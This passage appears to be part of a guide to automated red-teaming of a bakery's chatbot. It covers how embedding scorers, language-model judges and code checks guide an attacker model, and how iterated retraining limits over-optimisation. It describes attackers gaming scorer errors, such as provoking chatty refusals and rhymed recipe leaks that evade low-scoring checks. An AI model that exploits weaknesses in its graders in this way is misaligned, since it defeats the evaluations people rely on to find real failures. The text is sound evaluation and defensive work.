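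Averaging several encoders should reduce errors that differ between them, such as those caused by length or sticky tokens. It probably won't remove the bias toward topic over stance, because nearly all the encoders in Cao's polar bear example made that mistake, and their average would too. An encoder combined with a language-model judge and a code check may share fewer errors than three encoders, but the bakery would have to confirm this with labelled replies.

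### Replacing the scorer between rounds

A developer can also retrain the scorer on whatever has fooled it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this with small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected new ratings of the latest language model's outputs, trained a new reward model, and optimised the language model against it.

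Over-optimisation shrank each round, but most versions improved little after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the ratings from every round worked far better than using only the newest. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was the most reliable, because models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

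For the bakery, this would mean labelling a sample of the attacker's successes after each round, adding them to all the earlier labels, retraining the scorer and restarting the attacker. Without the restart, an attacker that has learned to provoke chatty refusals would begin the next round by provoking more of them. A simple classifier on top of the embeddings takes almost no time to retrain, so most of the work is in the labelling. Switching to another off-the-shelf encoder takes less work, but the new encoder may make the same mistakes. Success rates from different rounds are comparable only after one fixed judge has rescored the results of every round.

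### Choosing a design for the purpose

The aim of a quick internal search is to find a few real failures that someone can fix. A false success takes a minute to read, so an embedding score is a reasonable guide, ideally with a language-model judge to sort the highest-scoring finds. If code can check for the failure, the bakery should use code from the start. It should stop and change the scorer when the finds begin to look alike and turn out to be harmless.

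A published comparison of models needs more care, because the scorer's errors have to be similar for every model. A cosine threshold is a poor test of success because it makes a model that refuses at length look worse than one that refuses briefly. Using the cosine only to guide the search can produce the opposite bias. The attacker wastes more attempts on refusals from the model with longer refusals and finds fewer of its real leaks, so that model looks safer than it is even if the final judge is accurate. A better design guides the search with a rubric or code, gives every model the same number of attempts, and uses a fixed judge that is not part of the search to decide the results. People should label replies from each model so that readers can see whether the judge's error rates differ between models.

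For a release decision, missed failures matter most. A low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety if the search spent most of its attempts on replies that scored high but weren't real failures. It would be safer to run several searches with different kinds of scorer, use code to detect forbidden actions, and have people check both the successes and a sample of the rejected replies. If two searches each find 70% of the weaknesses and their misses are independent, together they find 91%. But if both scorers give low scores to recipes written as rhymes, the second search is unlikely to find a leaked recipe that the first one missed.
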